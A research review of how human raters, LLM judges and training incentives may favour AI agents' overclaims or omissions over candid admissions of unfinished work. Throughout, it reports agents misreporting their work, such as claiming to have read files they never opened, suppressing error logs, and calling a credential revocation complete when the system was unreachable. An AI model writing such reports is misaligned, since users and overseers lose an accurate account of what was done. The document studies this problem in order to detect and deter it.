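# Rater and user preferences against candid reports of unfinished work by AI agents

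## What raters and users see when an agent reports on its work

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps by calling tools. It opens files, runs commands or searches the web, and chooses each step based on what the last one returned. The surrounding software logs every message, tool call and result, and this record is called the agent's trajectory. When the agent stops, it writes a work report, which is a closing message telling the user what it did and what it found.

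Agents often finish only part of what a user asked for. They can then say so, leave it out of the report, or claim to have finished everything. Developers train agents on scores from people and programs, so if these judges favour confident claims of completion, training will push agents towards making them. Research on agents at work has mostly described what their reports contain and how closely people read them. Much of the evidence on which wording judges prefer comes from question answering, where the output is a single answer with no long record of work behind it.

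### One piece of work, three reports

Suppose a user asks an agent to review the 40 files of a small payments service and list the defects. The agent reads 24 files, finds three defects and stops, although nothing prevented it from opening the other 16. It could close in any of three ways. In an admission, the agent states which part it did not do:

> I read 24 of the 40 files and found three defects, listed below. I did not open the 16 files in the export and notification folders, so any defects there are still unreported.

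In an omission, the agent leaves the gap unmentioned without explicitly claiming to have covered everything:

> I reviewed the payments service, covering sign-in, charges, refunds and account data, and found three defects. Each entry below gives the file, the line and a suggested fix.

In an overclaim, the agent states as done something that its own trajectory shows it did not do:

> I read all 40 files in full and found three defects, listed below. Each entry gives the file, the line and a suggested fix.

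The list of defects is the same in each case. Reports that omit and reports that overclaim are both misleading, because a reader would probably assume the agent had reviewed the 16 unread files.

These labels follow *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave coding agents collections of 100 to 519 files to review and asked them to describe how they had scoped the review. Each collection was small enough for the commercial models to read in full. The researchers then compared each agent's account with its trajectory. Their test was lenient, since a file counted as touched if a single line unique to it reached the agent through a tool. Even so, about four in five of the incomplete reviews ended in a misleading report.

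The collected reports look much like the invented ones. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 mathematical proofs but reported that it had read all 240 in full. GPT-5.6-terra opened 136 of 221 program files and wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but an agent can compile a file without reading it. Claude Opus 5, on the same 240 proofs, reported that it had read 74 line by line, listed how many of those were in each folder, and called the unread proofs in the largest folder "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

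The definitions don't depend on the agent's intent or the quality of its work. An agent that reads every file and still misses a defect has not overclaimed if it reports only that it read them. Omission and overclaim are also harder to tell apart from each other than either is from admission. Smyth and colleagues had a language model classify each of 774 incomplete reviews eight times. Its verdicts were mixed on 69 of them, and in 43 of those they differed on whether the agent had claimed full coverage or only failed to disclose the gap.

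### How little of the work reaches the reader

Agents' work reports leave out most of the trajectory. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, examined 5,851 sessions that developers had recorded while using coding agents in their own projects. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. They also asked a language model to reconstruct the types of action the agent had taken from the report alone, and it recovered about a fifth of the log. No human readers took part, so this last figure measures the information in the report, not what a developer would gather from it.

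Some brevity is reasonable, since a report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log. The admission in the running example is as brief as the overclaim. But a four-claim summary looks much the same whether the agent read 24 files or 40, unless the agent gives the number. In the 2,327 sessions that contained a stated plan as well as a log and a report, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more the sequence of actions implied by its report resembled the plan rather than the log (a rank correlation of 0.55). Readers are therefore worst informed about what the agent did in the sessions where it departed furthest from its plan.

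Users can check an agent's work themselves rather than rely on its report, and some do. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. Afterwards, many skimmed its summary of changes, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or assumed that the agent had followed the agreed plan. One developer, however, read and approved every line, because colleagues made decisions based on that developer's exact knowledge of the code. Twelve of the 17 worked for the same company as the interviewers, and most delegated small tasks, where light supervision is less risky. The interviews date from the summer of 2025, and agents have since taken on longer jobs.

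In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four software engineers use a coding agent on one spreadsheet task. All four concentrated hard while planning. Two looked away from the screen while the agent worked, and at the end all four paid more attention to the output than to how the agent had produced it. None could say afterwards how many functions the finished script contained. Four people are too few to establish a rate, but their behaviour fits what the developers in the interviews said about themselves.

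When an agent writes code, the user can partly check the work by running it. When an agent reviews files, its only output is a list of defects, which doesn't show whether the agent skipped a file. A user who doubts the coverage has to go through the agent's trajectory or redo the review they wanted to hand over. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that the report is often the only account a developer reads before accepting the work, and that a later agent resuming the task may also have only the report to rely on.

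Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, put the problem into one inequality:

Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

Here g is the user's goal, τ the trajectory, R the final report, and Φ the degree of success that a trajectory or report appears to show when judged against the goal. If Φ is the share of files reviewed, the trajectory in the running example scores 24/40, or 0.6. The admission also scores 0.6, while the overclaim scores 1. The omission has no fixed score because it depends on what the reader assumes, and a reader who asked for all 40 files to be reviewed will probably assume that all 40 were. A judge who sees only R cannot notice the inequality.

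### From a judgment to a training signal

Judgments of agents' work come from paid raters, from language models and from users, and developers turn each into training in a different way.

Developers pay raters to score or compare outputs. A rater typically sees two outputs for the same request and picks the better one. The collected choices are called preference data. Raters did not need the work themselves and will not use its results, so a defect in one of the 16 unread files will never affect them.

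An LLM judge is a language model that a developer prompts to grade another model's output. The developer can use its grade directly as the reward in training, or use its choice between two outputs in place of a rater's. The developer may show it the whole trajectory or only the closing message. Yang and colleagues warn that an evaluator that credits a stated success without examining the records rewards the report instead of the work. Smyth and colleagues note that even a grader that inspects every step can return one score for the entire run, and that score then reinforces whatever the run contained, including the closing message.

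Users leave product signals, such as a thumbs-up, an accepted edit, a complaint or a return visit. Developers can train on these signals or use them to decide which version of an agent to release. Users bear the consequences of a missed defect, but a thumbs-up given the day the report arrives can't reflect a failure that happens a month later.

For choices between two outputs, the usual bridge to training is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that long predates language models. It assigns each output a score r and sets the probability that a judge chooses output A over output B:

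P(A chosen over B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(rA - rB)))

The chance that the judge picks A depends only on A's score minus B's. Equal scores give A a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a deficit of 1 gives 27%. A's lead can also be calculated from the judge's choices, as the natural logarithm of P/(1 - P), where P is the chance that the judge picks A. If raters chose the overclaim over the admission in 60 comparisons out of 100 (an invented figure), the overclaim's lead would be ln(60/40), or about 0.4.

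A reward model learns to produce such scores for outputs no judge has seen. Developers feed it pairs from the preference data and adjust it until the formula, applied to its scores, makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. This procedure doesn't separately measure whether a report is true. The scores of similar reports go up whether the judge chose a report because it identified a real defect or because the judge was impressed by a false claim to have read 40 files.

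Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the agent by scoring its outputs with the reward model and making high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. At the best attainable trade-off between reward and a penalty of weight β, training multiplies the odds of output A against output B by exp((rA - rB)/β). With β = 0.1 and the lead of 0.4 from above, an agent that was equally likely to write the overclaim and the admission would become more than 50 times as likely to write the overclaim as the admission. Actual training stops short of this optimum, and a reward model's scores only approximate the judges' preferences. Still, a mild majority among raters matters because optimization can turn a 60–40 split into a nearly fixed habit.

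### Disliking the gap and disliking the news of it

A judge who prefers a review of all 40 files to a review of 24 is right, and an agent should learn from that preference to read the remaining 16. This report concerns a different preference, against being told that 16 files remain, which ordinary ratings mix with the first.

Suppose a rater compares the admission with an accurate report on a complete review, and picks the complete review. The extra files may have decided it, or the absence of bad news, or some of each. As a simplification, let the score be a sum of w, for the work, and d, for the way the agent reports it. Then

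r(complete) - r(admission) = (w40 - w24) + (d_claim - d_admit)

and no number of such comparisons will separate the two brackets. If the rater instead compares the admission with the overclaim, both resting on the same 24 files, the work cancels:

r(overclaim) - r(admission) = d_claim - d_admit

Testing whether a judge penalizes disclosure requires a matched pair of reports on identical work, one that admits the work is unfinished and one that hides it.

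Comparing the average marks for candid and less candid reports can wrongly suggest that a judge punishes candour. In real runs, Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files and counted how many each review missed. Reviews that ended in an admission missed 76.8% of them, against 58.2% for overclaims, 42.0% for omissions and 32.4% for reviews that touched every file. This was partly because admissions were more common on the mathematical proofs, where the planted errors were generally harder to detect. A judge who knew everything and cared only about defects found would therefore have given the candid agents the lowest average marks, even though candour did not affect the marks.

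For a matched pair to be fair, the admission must also be useful. The admission in the running example names the unread folders, so the user knows where to look next. A vague admission such as "Some files may not have been fully covered" should be rated lower because it tells the user almost nothing. Yang and colleagues therefore propose comparing an overstated report, a faithful one and an over-hedged one based on the same work records, but they have not run the comparison.

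Even in a matched pair, a vote for the overclaim can have two causes. A rater who sees only the messages may believe the claim and think it describes the more thorough review. A rater who has seen the trajectory, and knows that the agent read 24 files either way, may still mark the admission down because it is unwelcome or sounds less competent. Both votes look the same in the preference data. Showing raters the trajectory could correct the false belief, but it would not change their dislike of the admission. Smyth and colleagues raise the possibility that graders rate disclosure below a claim of completeness and that this pressure helps produce overclaiming, but their experiments measured only what agents wrote, not how anyone would have scored it.

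## How human raters judge confidence, doubt and bad news

Research on how people judge answers, advice and bad news gives some indication of how raters would treat an agent's admission that its work is unfinished. Researchers have varied how confident an answer sounds, counted expressions of doubt in the outputs that raters reject, and compared persuasive falsehoods with corrections. Psychologists have run similar experiments on human advisers and messengers. None of these experiments used work reports. Most of the language models tested date from 2023 or earlier, so the findings about the models are out of date. The findings about raters are probably less so, since people's habits of judgment change more slowly than models do.

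### Confident wording hides errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone makes raters overlook mistakes. They had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and varied the style with instructions that the raters could not see. One instruction told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", another to respond in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way". Crowdworkers then judged 1,500 outputs. One group gave overall scores from 1 to 5, and a separate group marked errors, with instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers checked a subset of the outputs themselves. The figures for factual errors, which exclude refusals, were:

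| Style of the output | Crowdworkers marked an error in | The researchers found an error in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers marked the fewest errors in the assertive outputs, where the researchers found the most. Cautious outputs tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be false. The researchers' percentages are rough because they checked 300 outputs across five styles, or about 60 per style, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% is fewer than ten outputs. The crowdworkers' percentages come from about five times as many outputs, and the error rate they reported falls steadily as the tone becomes more assertive.

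In the overall scores, assertiveness correlated with quality (0.68), and the cautious outputs came last. This doesn't clearly show that raters disliked the cautious tone, because the cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24% and changed the content of the answers. Asked how to make sloe gin, one model wrote that it didn't know much about the subject and described ordinary gin instead. Anyone who wanted the recipe would mark that answer down, whatever its tone. Hosking and colleagues could not tell whether assertive wording raises scores or whether good outputs seem assertive because they are good.

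In another part of their study, crowdworkers scored 900 outputs, a different group marked the errors, and the researchers calculated how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Raters also agreed more about refusals than about factual errors, probably because factual errors take more work to find. An overclaim is a factual error, while an admission of unfinished work is closer to a refusal, since the agent tells the user that it did not do something it could have done. If raters judged work reports the same way, they would penalize the overclaim less than the admission. The comparison isn't exact, because the instructions for marking errors said that a poor attempt at a request was not a refusal, and an agent that reviews 24 of 40 files has at least made an attempt.

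Noticing one fault also affected how the crowdworkers judged others. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues paired some outputs with requests they did not answer. Raters correctly marked these outputs as irrelevant, but they also marked more of them as factually wrong, although a mismatch with the request does not affect whether a statement is true. A rater put off by the admission in the running example might likewise judge the list of three defects beneath it more harshly.

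### Doubt loses votes, but emphasis does not win them

Raters who prefer confident answers may be rewarding emphasis or punishing doubt. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for both in four preference datasets used for an open-source reward model. They searched for strengtheners, such as "I'm 100% certain", and weakeners, such as "I'm not sure, maybe", and called a text with neither a plain statement. The name of one dataset, Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise, suggests that humans did not make all of the choices.

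Weakeners, which express doubt, appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Strengtheners, which express certainty, were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%), so they brought no advantage. In direct comparisons, judges chose plain texts 9% more often than strengthened ones. They chose weakened texts 8% less often than strengthened ones and 9% less often than plain ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that annotators are biased against doubt and have no bias for certainty. Their figures support this, but plain texts beat strengthened ones by as much as they beat weakened ones. The evidence that judges penalized doubt more than certainty is that they also chose weakened texts less often than strengthened ones.

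These margins are small. If the 9% is the difference between the two sides' shares of the vote, raters chose the plain text over the weakened one in about 54.5% of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this gives plain texts a score lead of ln(54.5/45.5), or about 0.18. That is less than half the 0.4 lead in the invented example of raters choosing an overclaim. Optimization with β = 0.1 would still multiply the odds of plain against weakened wording by about six.

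Raters may also have been right to reject some of the doubtful texts. When Zhou and colleagues put multiple-choice questions to nine language models, 53% of the answers that expressed certainty were correct, against 32% of those that expressed doubt. If the preference datasets followed a similar pattern, raters who rejected doubtful texts would often have been rejecting wrong ones.

The researchers' test of the reward model is less open to this objection, because they kept the questions the same and varied only the wording. They asked for the capitals of various countries and scored responses that used phrases such as "I think it's". Plain responses scored 4.03 on average, strengthened ones 0.82 and weakened ones -1.86, so expressing doubt lowered the score more than adding emphasis did. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and weakened wording would mean that the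 plain response would be chosen more than 99% of the time, which is far more lopsided than the choices in the datasets. A reward model's bias can therefore be much stronger than that of the people it learned from.

Not rewarding emphasis does little to discourage misleading reports, because an overclaim doesn't need emphasis. "I read all 40 files in full" is a plain statement, and so is every sentence of the omission in the running example. Readers also seem to take plain wording as a sign of certainty. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 participants difficult questions about capital cities, along with the opening words of an imaginary AI agent's reply. Over 106 questions, each participant decided whether to rely on the agent or look the answer up later. They relied on nearly 90% of both the strengthened and the plain replies, but on only about 10% of the weakened ones. A reader who takes an unqualified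 answer as certain would probably also take an unqualified review as complete, though the experiment tested only answers.

The evidence for the penalty on doubt still comes from datasets and a reward model from 2023 or earlier, because no newer replication has been found.

### Persuasive falsehoods against corrections

A rater who prefers an agent's overclaim to its admission of unfinished work is choosing an agreeable falsehood over an unwelcome truth. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested a similar choice on questions of fact. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that people use only ten percent of their brains, and imagined a user who stated each one and asked for a comment. For each, they produced one reply that corrected the user and explained the error, and another that agreed. To make the agreeing reply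 as convincing as possible, they generated 4,096 versions and kept the one a reward model scored highest. They had five crowdworkers compare each pair, for 1,330 judgments in all, and told them not to check facts elsewhere.

The crowdworkers usually preferred the truthful reply to a highly polished falsehood, even though they could not check which was true. They did so less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize as false. Their preference counts against the idea that raters simply reward whatever sounds agreeable. But they were not the users who held the misconceptions, so the correction did not contradict anything they had said. Paid raters of agents' work are similarly detached, so the experiment gives some reason to hope that they would accept an admission of unfinished work more calmly than the user would.

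The researchers also scored the replies with the reward model used to train Claude 2, a chatbot that Anthropic released in 2023. The reward model scored the persuasive falsehood higher than a bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. The bare corrections were single, tentative sentences that gave no reason, such as "I don't think that's right". When the correction came with an explanation, the reward model usually scored it higher than the falsehood, but the falsehood still scored higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. The penalty for an unwelcome truth thus depends partly on how much useful detail comes with it. An agent that says which folders it left unread may be rated higher than one that only mentions a gap, although Sharma and colleagues tested neither kind of admission.

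Preference data show a similar mixture. Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of responses from a dataset that Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants, and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features. They then estimated how each feature affected the chance that a rater would choose a response. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, and in some versions of the analysis an authoritative tone was even stronger. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen, but no single feature changed that chance by more than about 6%.

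In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (October 2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta re-examined the claim about agreement and found a weak and uneven pattern. They had a language model grade how far each response agreed with the user, then took the share of comparisons in which the preferred response agreed more and subtracted the share in which it agreed less. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, where crowdworkers judged responses as if they had written the requests themselves. It was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators in five countries. In every dataset, the most common result was that both responses agreed with the user equally.

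Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators leaned slightly against it, by 2.3 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the differences reflect who the raters were, which examples they saw and what their instructions asked. The Meta study measured only agreement with users, which is different from candour about unfinished work. If any penalty for admitting unfinished work varies in the same way, there may be no single figure for it, and its size would depend partly on the developer's choice of raters and instructions.

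### Advisers who hedge and messengers who bring bad news

Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, review research on how people express doubt. They report that confident speakers persuade listeners at first but lose credibility when they prove to be wrong, while hedged statements build more lasting trust.

Zhou and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they let people learn from experience with Marvin. In each version of this experiment, 25 new participants played 50 rounds. They gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and saw the result after each round. The researchers dropped the worst-scoring fifth to exclude people who weren't trying. When Marvin's wording matched its accuracy, participants made the right decision 97% of the time. In the overconfident version, Marvin confidently gave five wrong answers during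 the first 20 rounds. Participants were right 76% of the time during those rounds and only 86% afterwards, even though Marvin's wording had become reliable. When Marvin instead gave five needlessly doubtful answers, participants' accuracy was lower at first, at 66%, but then rose to 98%.

People can therefore learn to value well-placed doubt, but both the participants and the listeners in the adviser research found out who had been right. A rater who compares two closing messages and moves on to the next pair gets no such feedback. The relevant research for that rater is on first impressions, which favour the confident speaker.

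An admission is also bad news, and people tend to dislike whoever brings bad news. John, Blunden and Liu found this in eleven experiments with messengers who had not caused the news (*Shooting the Messenger*, 2019). In one preregistered laboratory experiment, participants found the bearers of bad news relatively unlikeable even though a random drawing had determined the news. The dislike was weaker when people knew that the messenger meant well.

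An agent that reports skipping 16 files caused the bad news it delivers, unlike an innocent messenger. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, draws a related distinction in its account of the experiments. People often think badly of those who give them negative feedback, and they may have grounds to, because the critic could be biased. A messenger with no control over the news gives them no such grounds. A rater who marks down an agent for skipping files also has a good reason. In a matched pair, though, the agent skipped the same files in both versions, so a rater who knows this has equal reason to blame both. Any extra dislike of the version that admits it would then resemble the reaction to an innocent messenger.

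John and colleagues' main finding also concerns likeability rather than ratings, and someone can dislike a messenger but still find the message useful. Their result on motives suggests a variation to test on agents, in which the agent admits that it left folders unread and explains that it is naming them so that the user can check them.

### From "I may be wrong" to "I did not read 16 files"

Raters probably react to an admission of unfinished work in some of the same ways as to a hedge, since both make an output look less valuable. The more similar the reactions are, the more we can learn about work reports from the experiments on doubt. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that raters judge an output with both strengths and weaknesses by whichever aspect is most salient, and that time pressure leads them to rely on superficial features. An admission draws raters' attention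 to a weakness that an overclaim about the same work would hide.

The position of the admission may matter too. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked raters' mouse movements as they read pairs of responses and found that they tended to skip the latter part. If an agent lists its defects and mentions the unread files at the end, some raters may never reach the admission and would score the report as if the agent had left it out. The admission would then neither lower nor raise the score.

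Unlike a hedge, an admission shows where the problem lies. If an agent lists three defects and adds "I may be wrong", everything in the answer becomes less useful, and the user would have to recheck the defects and go through all 40 files again. If the agent instead adds "I did not open the 16 files in the export and notification folders", the three defects remain as credible as before and the user has only those files left to search.

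An admission is also exact. "24 of the 40 files" gives the reader a number with one meaning, and anyone with the trajectory can check it. Expressions of doubt are vague. In the research that Ulmer and colleagues review, people used and understood the word "possible" to mean probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%. The same survey reports that listeners tend to prefer uncertainty in numbers while speakers tend to prefer words, although this varies with the setting.

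Zhou and colleagues' method would probably not classify the admission in the running example as doubtful. They identified doubt by searching for phrases from a list of 105 weakeners, and "I did not open the 16 files" contains no phrase like "maybe" or "I'm not sure". It would count as a plain statement, the kind that judges preferred. A vague admission such as "Some files may not have been fully covered" is much closer to a weakener. Their finding is therefore better evidence of a penalty on vague admissions than on precise ones.

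Doubt is often unavoidable, because some questions have no certain answer however much effort goes into them. The agent in the example, however, could have opened the other 16 files and didn't, so raters might resent an honest "I stopped early" even if they would forgive an honest "I'm not sure". They could penalize the admission less than doubt because it is more useful, or more because they blame the agent for stopping. The experiments on answers don't show which effect is stronger.

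### No matched-pair test with human raters

There is no known experiment in which human raters compared an admission of unfinished work with an omission or an overclaim about the same agent's work. The closest experiment, in *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), used a benchmark instead of human raters. It tested embodied agents, which act on objects in their surroundings and end each task with a report such as "success" or "fail". The researchers replaced only the closing report in recorded runs of 1,000 tasks, leaving the agent's actions and the final state unchanged.

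The benchmark checked the final state itself, so on tasks with a goal to achieve, a claim of success earned credit only if the agent had achieved the goal. Choosing at random between reporting success and reporting failure earned roughly half the credit that accurate reports did. An agent that had failed earned nothing whether it claimed success or admitted the failure, so checking the outcome removed the reward for overclaiming without adding one for admitting failure.

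Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied the reports that agents write in real projects and found that they left out about 1.6 percentage points more of the agent's actions in sessions where the developer later changed or removed code the agent had written. The study didn't include ratings of the reports, so it can't show whether developers noticed or minded the omissions.

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) nevertheless treats the rater penalty as established. DeVilling writes that human raters "penalize responses that admit uncertainty" and argues that RLHF therefore produces models that speak confidently whether or not they have grounds to. The paper is a philosophical argument that relies on earlier research for its claim about raters, and that claim is stronger than the experiments support. Raters in Zhou and colleagues' datasets disfavored doubt by only small margins, and Sharma and colleagues'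 crowdworkers mostly chose the truth when it came with an explanation. DeVilling is also writing about models that lack the knowledge to answer, whereas an agent that stopped after 24 files has a record of which ones it opened.

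## Why hiding a gap pays when the rater cannot see the work

A rater who doesn't mind doubt or bad news can still score an overclaim above an admission. Suppose a rater sees only the closing message and cares only about how much work the agent did, valuing a review of all 40 files at 10 and a review of 24 at 6. The rater gives the claim "I read all 40 files in full" a 70% chance of being true and scores it at its expected value, 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8. The rater believes an admission that the agent read only 24 files, and scores it 6. A report that doesn't say how many files the agent read scores 8 if the rater thinks a full review and a review of 24 files are equally likely.

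*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out the general case mathematically and tests it only on simulated raters. It therefore concerns the incentives that arise when raters have a limited view of the work, not how people rate in practice.

### Scoring what the rater believes happened

In the paper's model, an agent follows a policy, which is a rule for choosing its next action. Each run produces a trajectory s with a true value G(s). The rater sees only an observation O(s), such as a log, and forms a belief B, which gives a probability to each trajectory s′ that might lie behind it. The score is the average true value under that belief:

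G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

A policy π's true performance J(π) and apparent performance J_obs(π) are averages over all the runs it produces. The rater chooses between outputs according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with G_obs as the score. If the developer treats those choices as though the rater had seen everything, RLHF with unlimited comparisons favours the policy with the highest J_obs, regardless of its true performance J.

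Lang and colleagues split the rater's mistakes into two quantities. The overestimation error of a trajectory is the amount by which its score exceeds its true value, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which its true value exceeds its score, or zero. In the running example they are:

| Work and report | True value of the work | Score | Overestimation | Underestimation |
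|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 files, admission | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 24 files, overclaim | 6 | 8.8 | 2.8 | 0 |
| 40 files, accurate claim | 10 | 8.8 | 0 | 1.2 |

The agent that read everything scores no higher than the one that only said it did, so reading the last 16 files does not raise the score of an agent that overclaims.

The paper defines two failures by comparing a policy with a reference policy, here the truly best one. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and its apparent performance are both higher than the reference policy's. It shows overjustification if its average underestimation error and its true performance are both lower, meaning that it gave up real value to look good. Neither definition refers to what the agent intends. The paper illustrates overjustification with a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's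 work, when 15 minutes would have been enough and the rest could have gone to planning. An agent that read all 40 files might similarly paste in notes on every one to prove it. If the notes lower the true value from 10 to 9.5 but remove all of the rater's doubt, the score rises from 8.8 to 9.5.

The main theorem assumes that the same state always looks the same to the rater, that the truly best policy does not have the highest apparent performance, and that the policy RLHF selects is not truly the best. Under these assumptions, the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the best policy.

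The proof is short. For any trajectory, overestimation minus underestimation equals score minus true value, and the same holds for a policy's averages:

(average overestimation) - (average underestimation) = J_obs - J

The selected policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best policy, so its right-hand side is larger. Its left-hand side must be larger too, which requires more overestimation, less underestimation or both. More overestimation combined with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and less underestimation combined with the lower J is overjustification. The result also covers direct preference optimization, which trains a model on raters' choices without a separate reward model.

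Lang and colleagues leave agents' statements out of the model, so the rater's view depends only on the state of the agent's surroundings. They mention as a further problem an AI system that manages someone's assets and falsely says they are growing. The theorem should still apply to work reports if a written report counts as part of the state, because the proof allows the rater to believe anything on reading it. But it would apply only if the true value is lower for a false report than for an honest one. If users valued 24 files equally under either report, overclaiming would raise the score without lowering the true value.

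*DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception by agents, describes an agent that was assigned to revoke a credential and reported the job as complete. The agent had recognized that it could not reach the system and did not know whether the credential was still valid. Across the benchmark's three tasks, agents deceived more often when the test gave them an incentive to. The incentives were part of the test, not of training, so the result doesn't show that RLHF produces such reports.

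### Suppressed error messages

In the paper's main example, an agent installs drivers for a graphics card and may then try to install CUDA, software that lets programs compute on the card. The rater reads the log. The agent can run the CUDA installation normally, which logs success or failure, or redirect its error messages so that only success leaves a trace. Installing the drivers is worth 1, a working CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. Hiding a failure subtracts a further r, because the rater would rather know. If h is the rater's suspicion, on seeing no mention of CUDA, that the agent hid a failure, the outcomes are:

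| After installing the drivers, the agent | Log entry on CUDA | True value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| stops | none | 1 | 1 - h(5 + r) |
| tries, fails and hides the error | none | -4 - r | 1 - h(5 + r) |
| tries, fails and shows the error | failure | -4 | -4 |
| tries and succeeds | success | 11 | 11 |

Hiding a failure scores higher than showing it whenever 1 - h(5 + r) > -4, or h < 5/(5 + r). With r = 1, the threshold is 5/6, or about 83%. A rater who is 80% sure that silence conceals a failure still gives it -3.8, compared with -4 for a failure the agent shows, because there is a 20% chance that the agent merely stopped. If raters minded concealment more, with r = 5, the threshold would fall to 50%.

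Hiding the failure is like an omission, since the agent states nothing false. In a second example, silence also affects how much work the agent does. The agent installs Python and can then install NumPy, a numerical library. The default command prints an error if the installation fails and nothing if it succeeds, so a rater who sees no message can't tell whether the installation succeeded or the agent never tried it. A successful installation adds 5 and a failed one subtracts 1. A verbose option prints proof of success, but the clutter subtracts 1. If the installation works half the time, trying it with the default command is best, with an average gain of 2.

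Suppose the rater takes silence to mean success 90% of the time. Skipping NumPy then scores 4.5, far more than an honest attempt that risks a visible error, so RLHF selects an agent that skips it. The same happens at any level of trust above 30%. Below that, RLHF selects the verbose command, which gains only 1.5 on average, because proof is now worth the extra output. A rater who trusts silence more therefore gets less work done, though with less unwanted output.

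Lang and colleagues simulated both examples by giving a reward model the choice probabilities of an artificial rater and then computing the best policy under its scores. They varied the rater's suspicion and the penalty for hiding errors. In the CUDA example, the agent's behaviour changed exactly where the formula predicts, and in the NumPy example it matched the prediction in all but four settings. These simulations confirm the arithmetic, but the artificial rater was built to follow the choice rule, and real raters may not. Lang and colleagues call the rule optimistic and expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad.

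### How often a rater must catch an overclaim

So far nobody has checked anything. Let c be the chance of detection, meaning the probability that whoever assigns the score discovers that the report is false. Suppose a detected overclaim scores 2 and an undetected one still scores 8.8. On average, overclaiming then earns

8.8(1 - c) + 2c = 8.8 - 6.8c

and beats the admission's 6 as long as c is below 2.8/6.8, or about 41%. If raters also take a point off admissions, out of the kind of dislike that experiments on doubt and bad news suggest, the admission earns 5 and the threshold rises to 3.8/6.8, or about 56%. One point of distaste thus means that raters must catch 15 more overclaims in every hundred.

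These scores are invented, but the threshold has a general form. If an undetected overclaim scores g more than an admission and a detected one scores l less, overclaiming has the higher expected score until c reaches g/(g + l). Here g is 2.8 and l is 4. Developers can therefore deter overclaiming with a heavier penalty as well as with more checking. If a detected overclaim scored -8 instead of 2, l would be 14 and the threshold about 17%. But a heavier penalty also falls on truthful agents whenever a checker wrongly accuses them.

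Checking slightly raises the break-even chance of detection, because a rater who knows that a report has passed a check should trust it more. If 70% of the claims are true and the check catches a share c of the false ones, the claims that pass are true with probability 0.7/(1 - 0.3c). Each false report that passes then earns more than 8.8, and the break-even chance rises from 41% to about 45%.

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the earlier theorem as a bound for language-model agents. It defines a policy's evaluation error as its apparent performance minus its true performance. A worse policy can look best only if its evaluation error exceeds the best policy's by at least the difference in their true performance. The running example meets this bound exactly. The overclaim's error is 2.8 and the accurate full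 review's is -1.2. The difference of 4 equals the difference in true value between the two reviews, so they tie at 8.8.

In the system that Li and colleagues propose, a monitor reads the whole trajectory and accuses the agent of any deception it finds. A separate verifier checks each accusation, and the agent is penalised if the accusation is upheld. They prove that honest behaviour does better than deception if the expected penalty for every deceptive policy exceeds that policy's gain from evaluation error. In the break-even calculation, the expected penalty is 6.8c and the gain is 2.8. Their first proof assumes a perfect verifier, and a second allows small errors.

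### When distrust helps and when it hurts honest agents

A rater who repeatedly hears "done" and then finds gaps should stop believing it. This distrust could correct the incentive to hide gaps without any checking of individual reports, depending on what the rater knows about each agent and how a suspected falsehood affects the rating.

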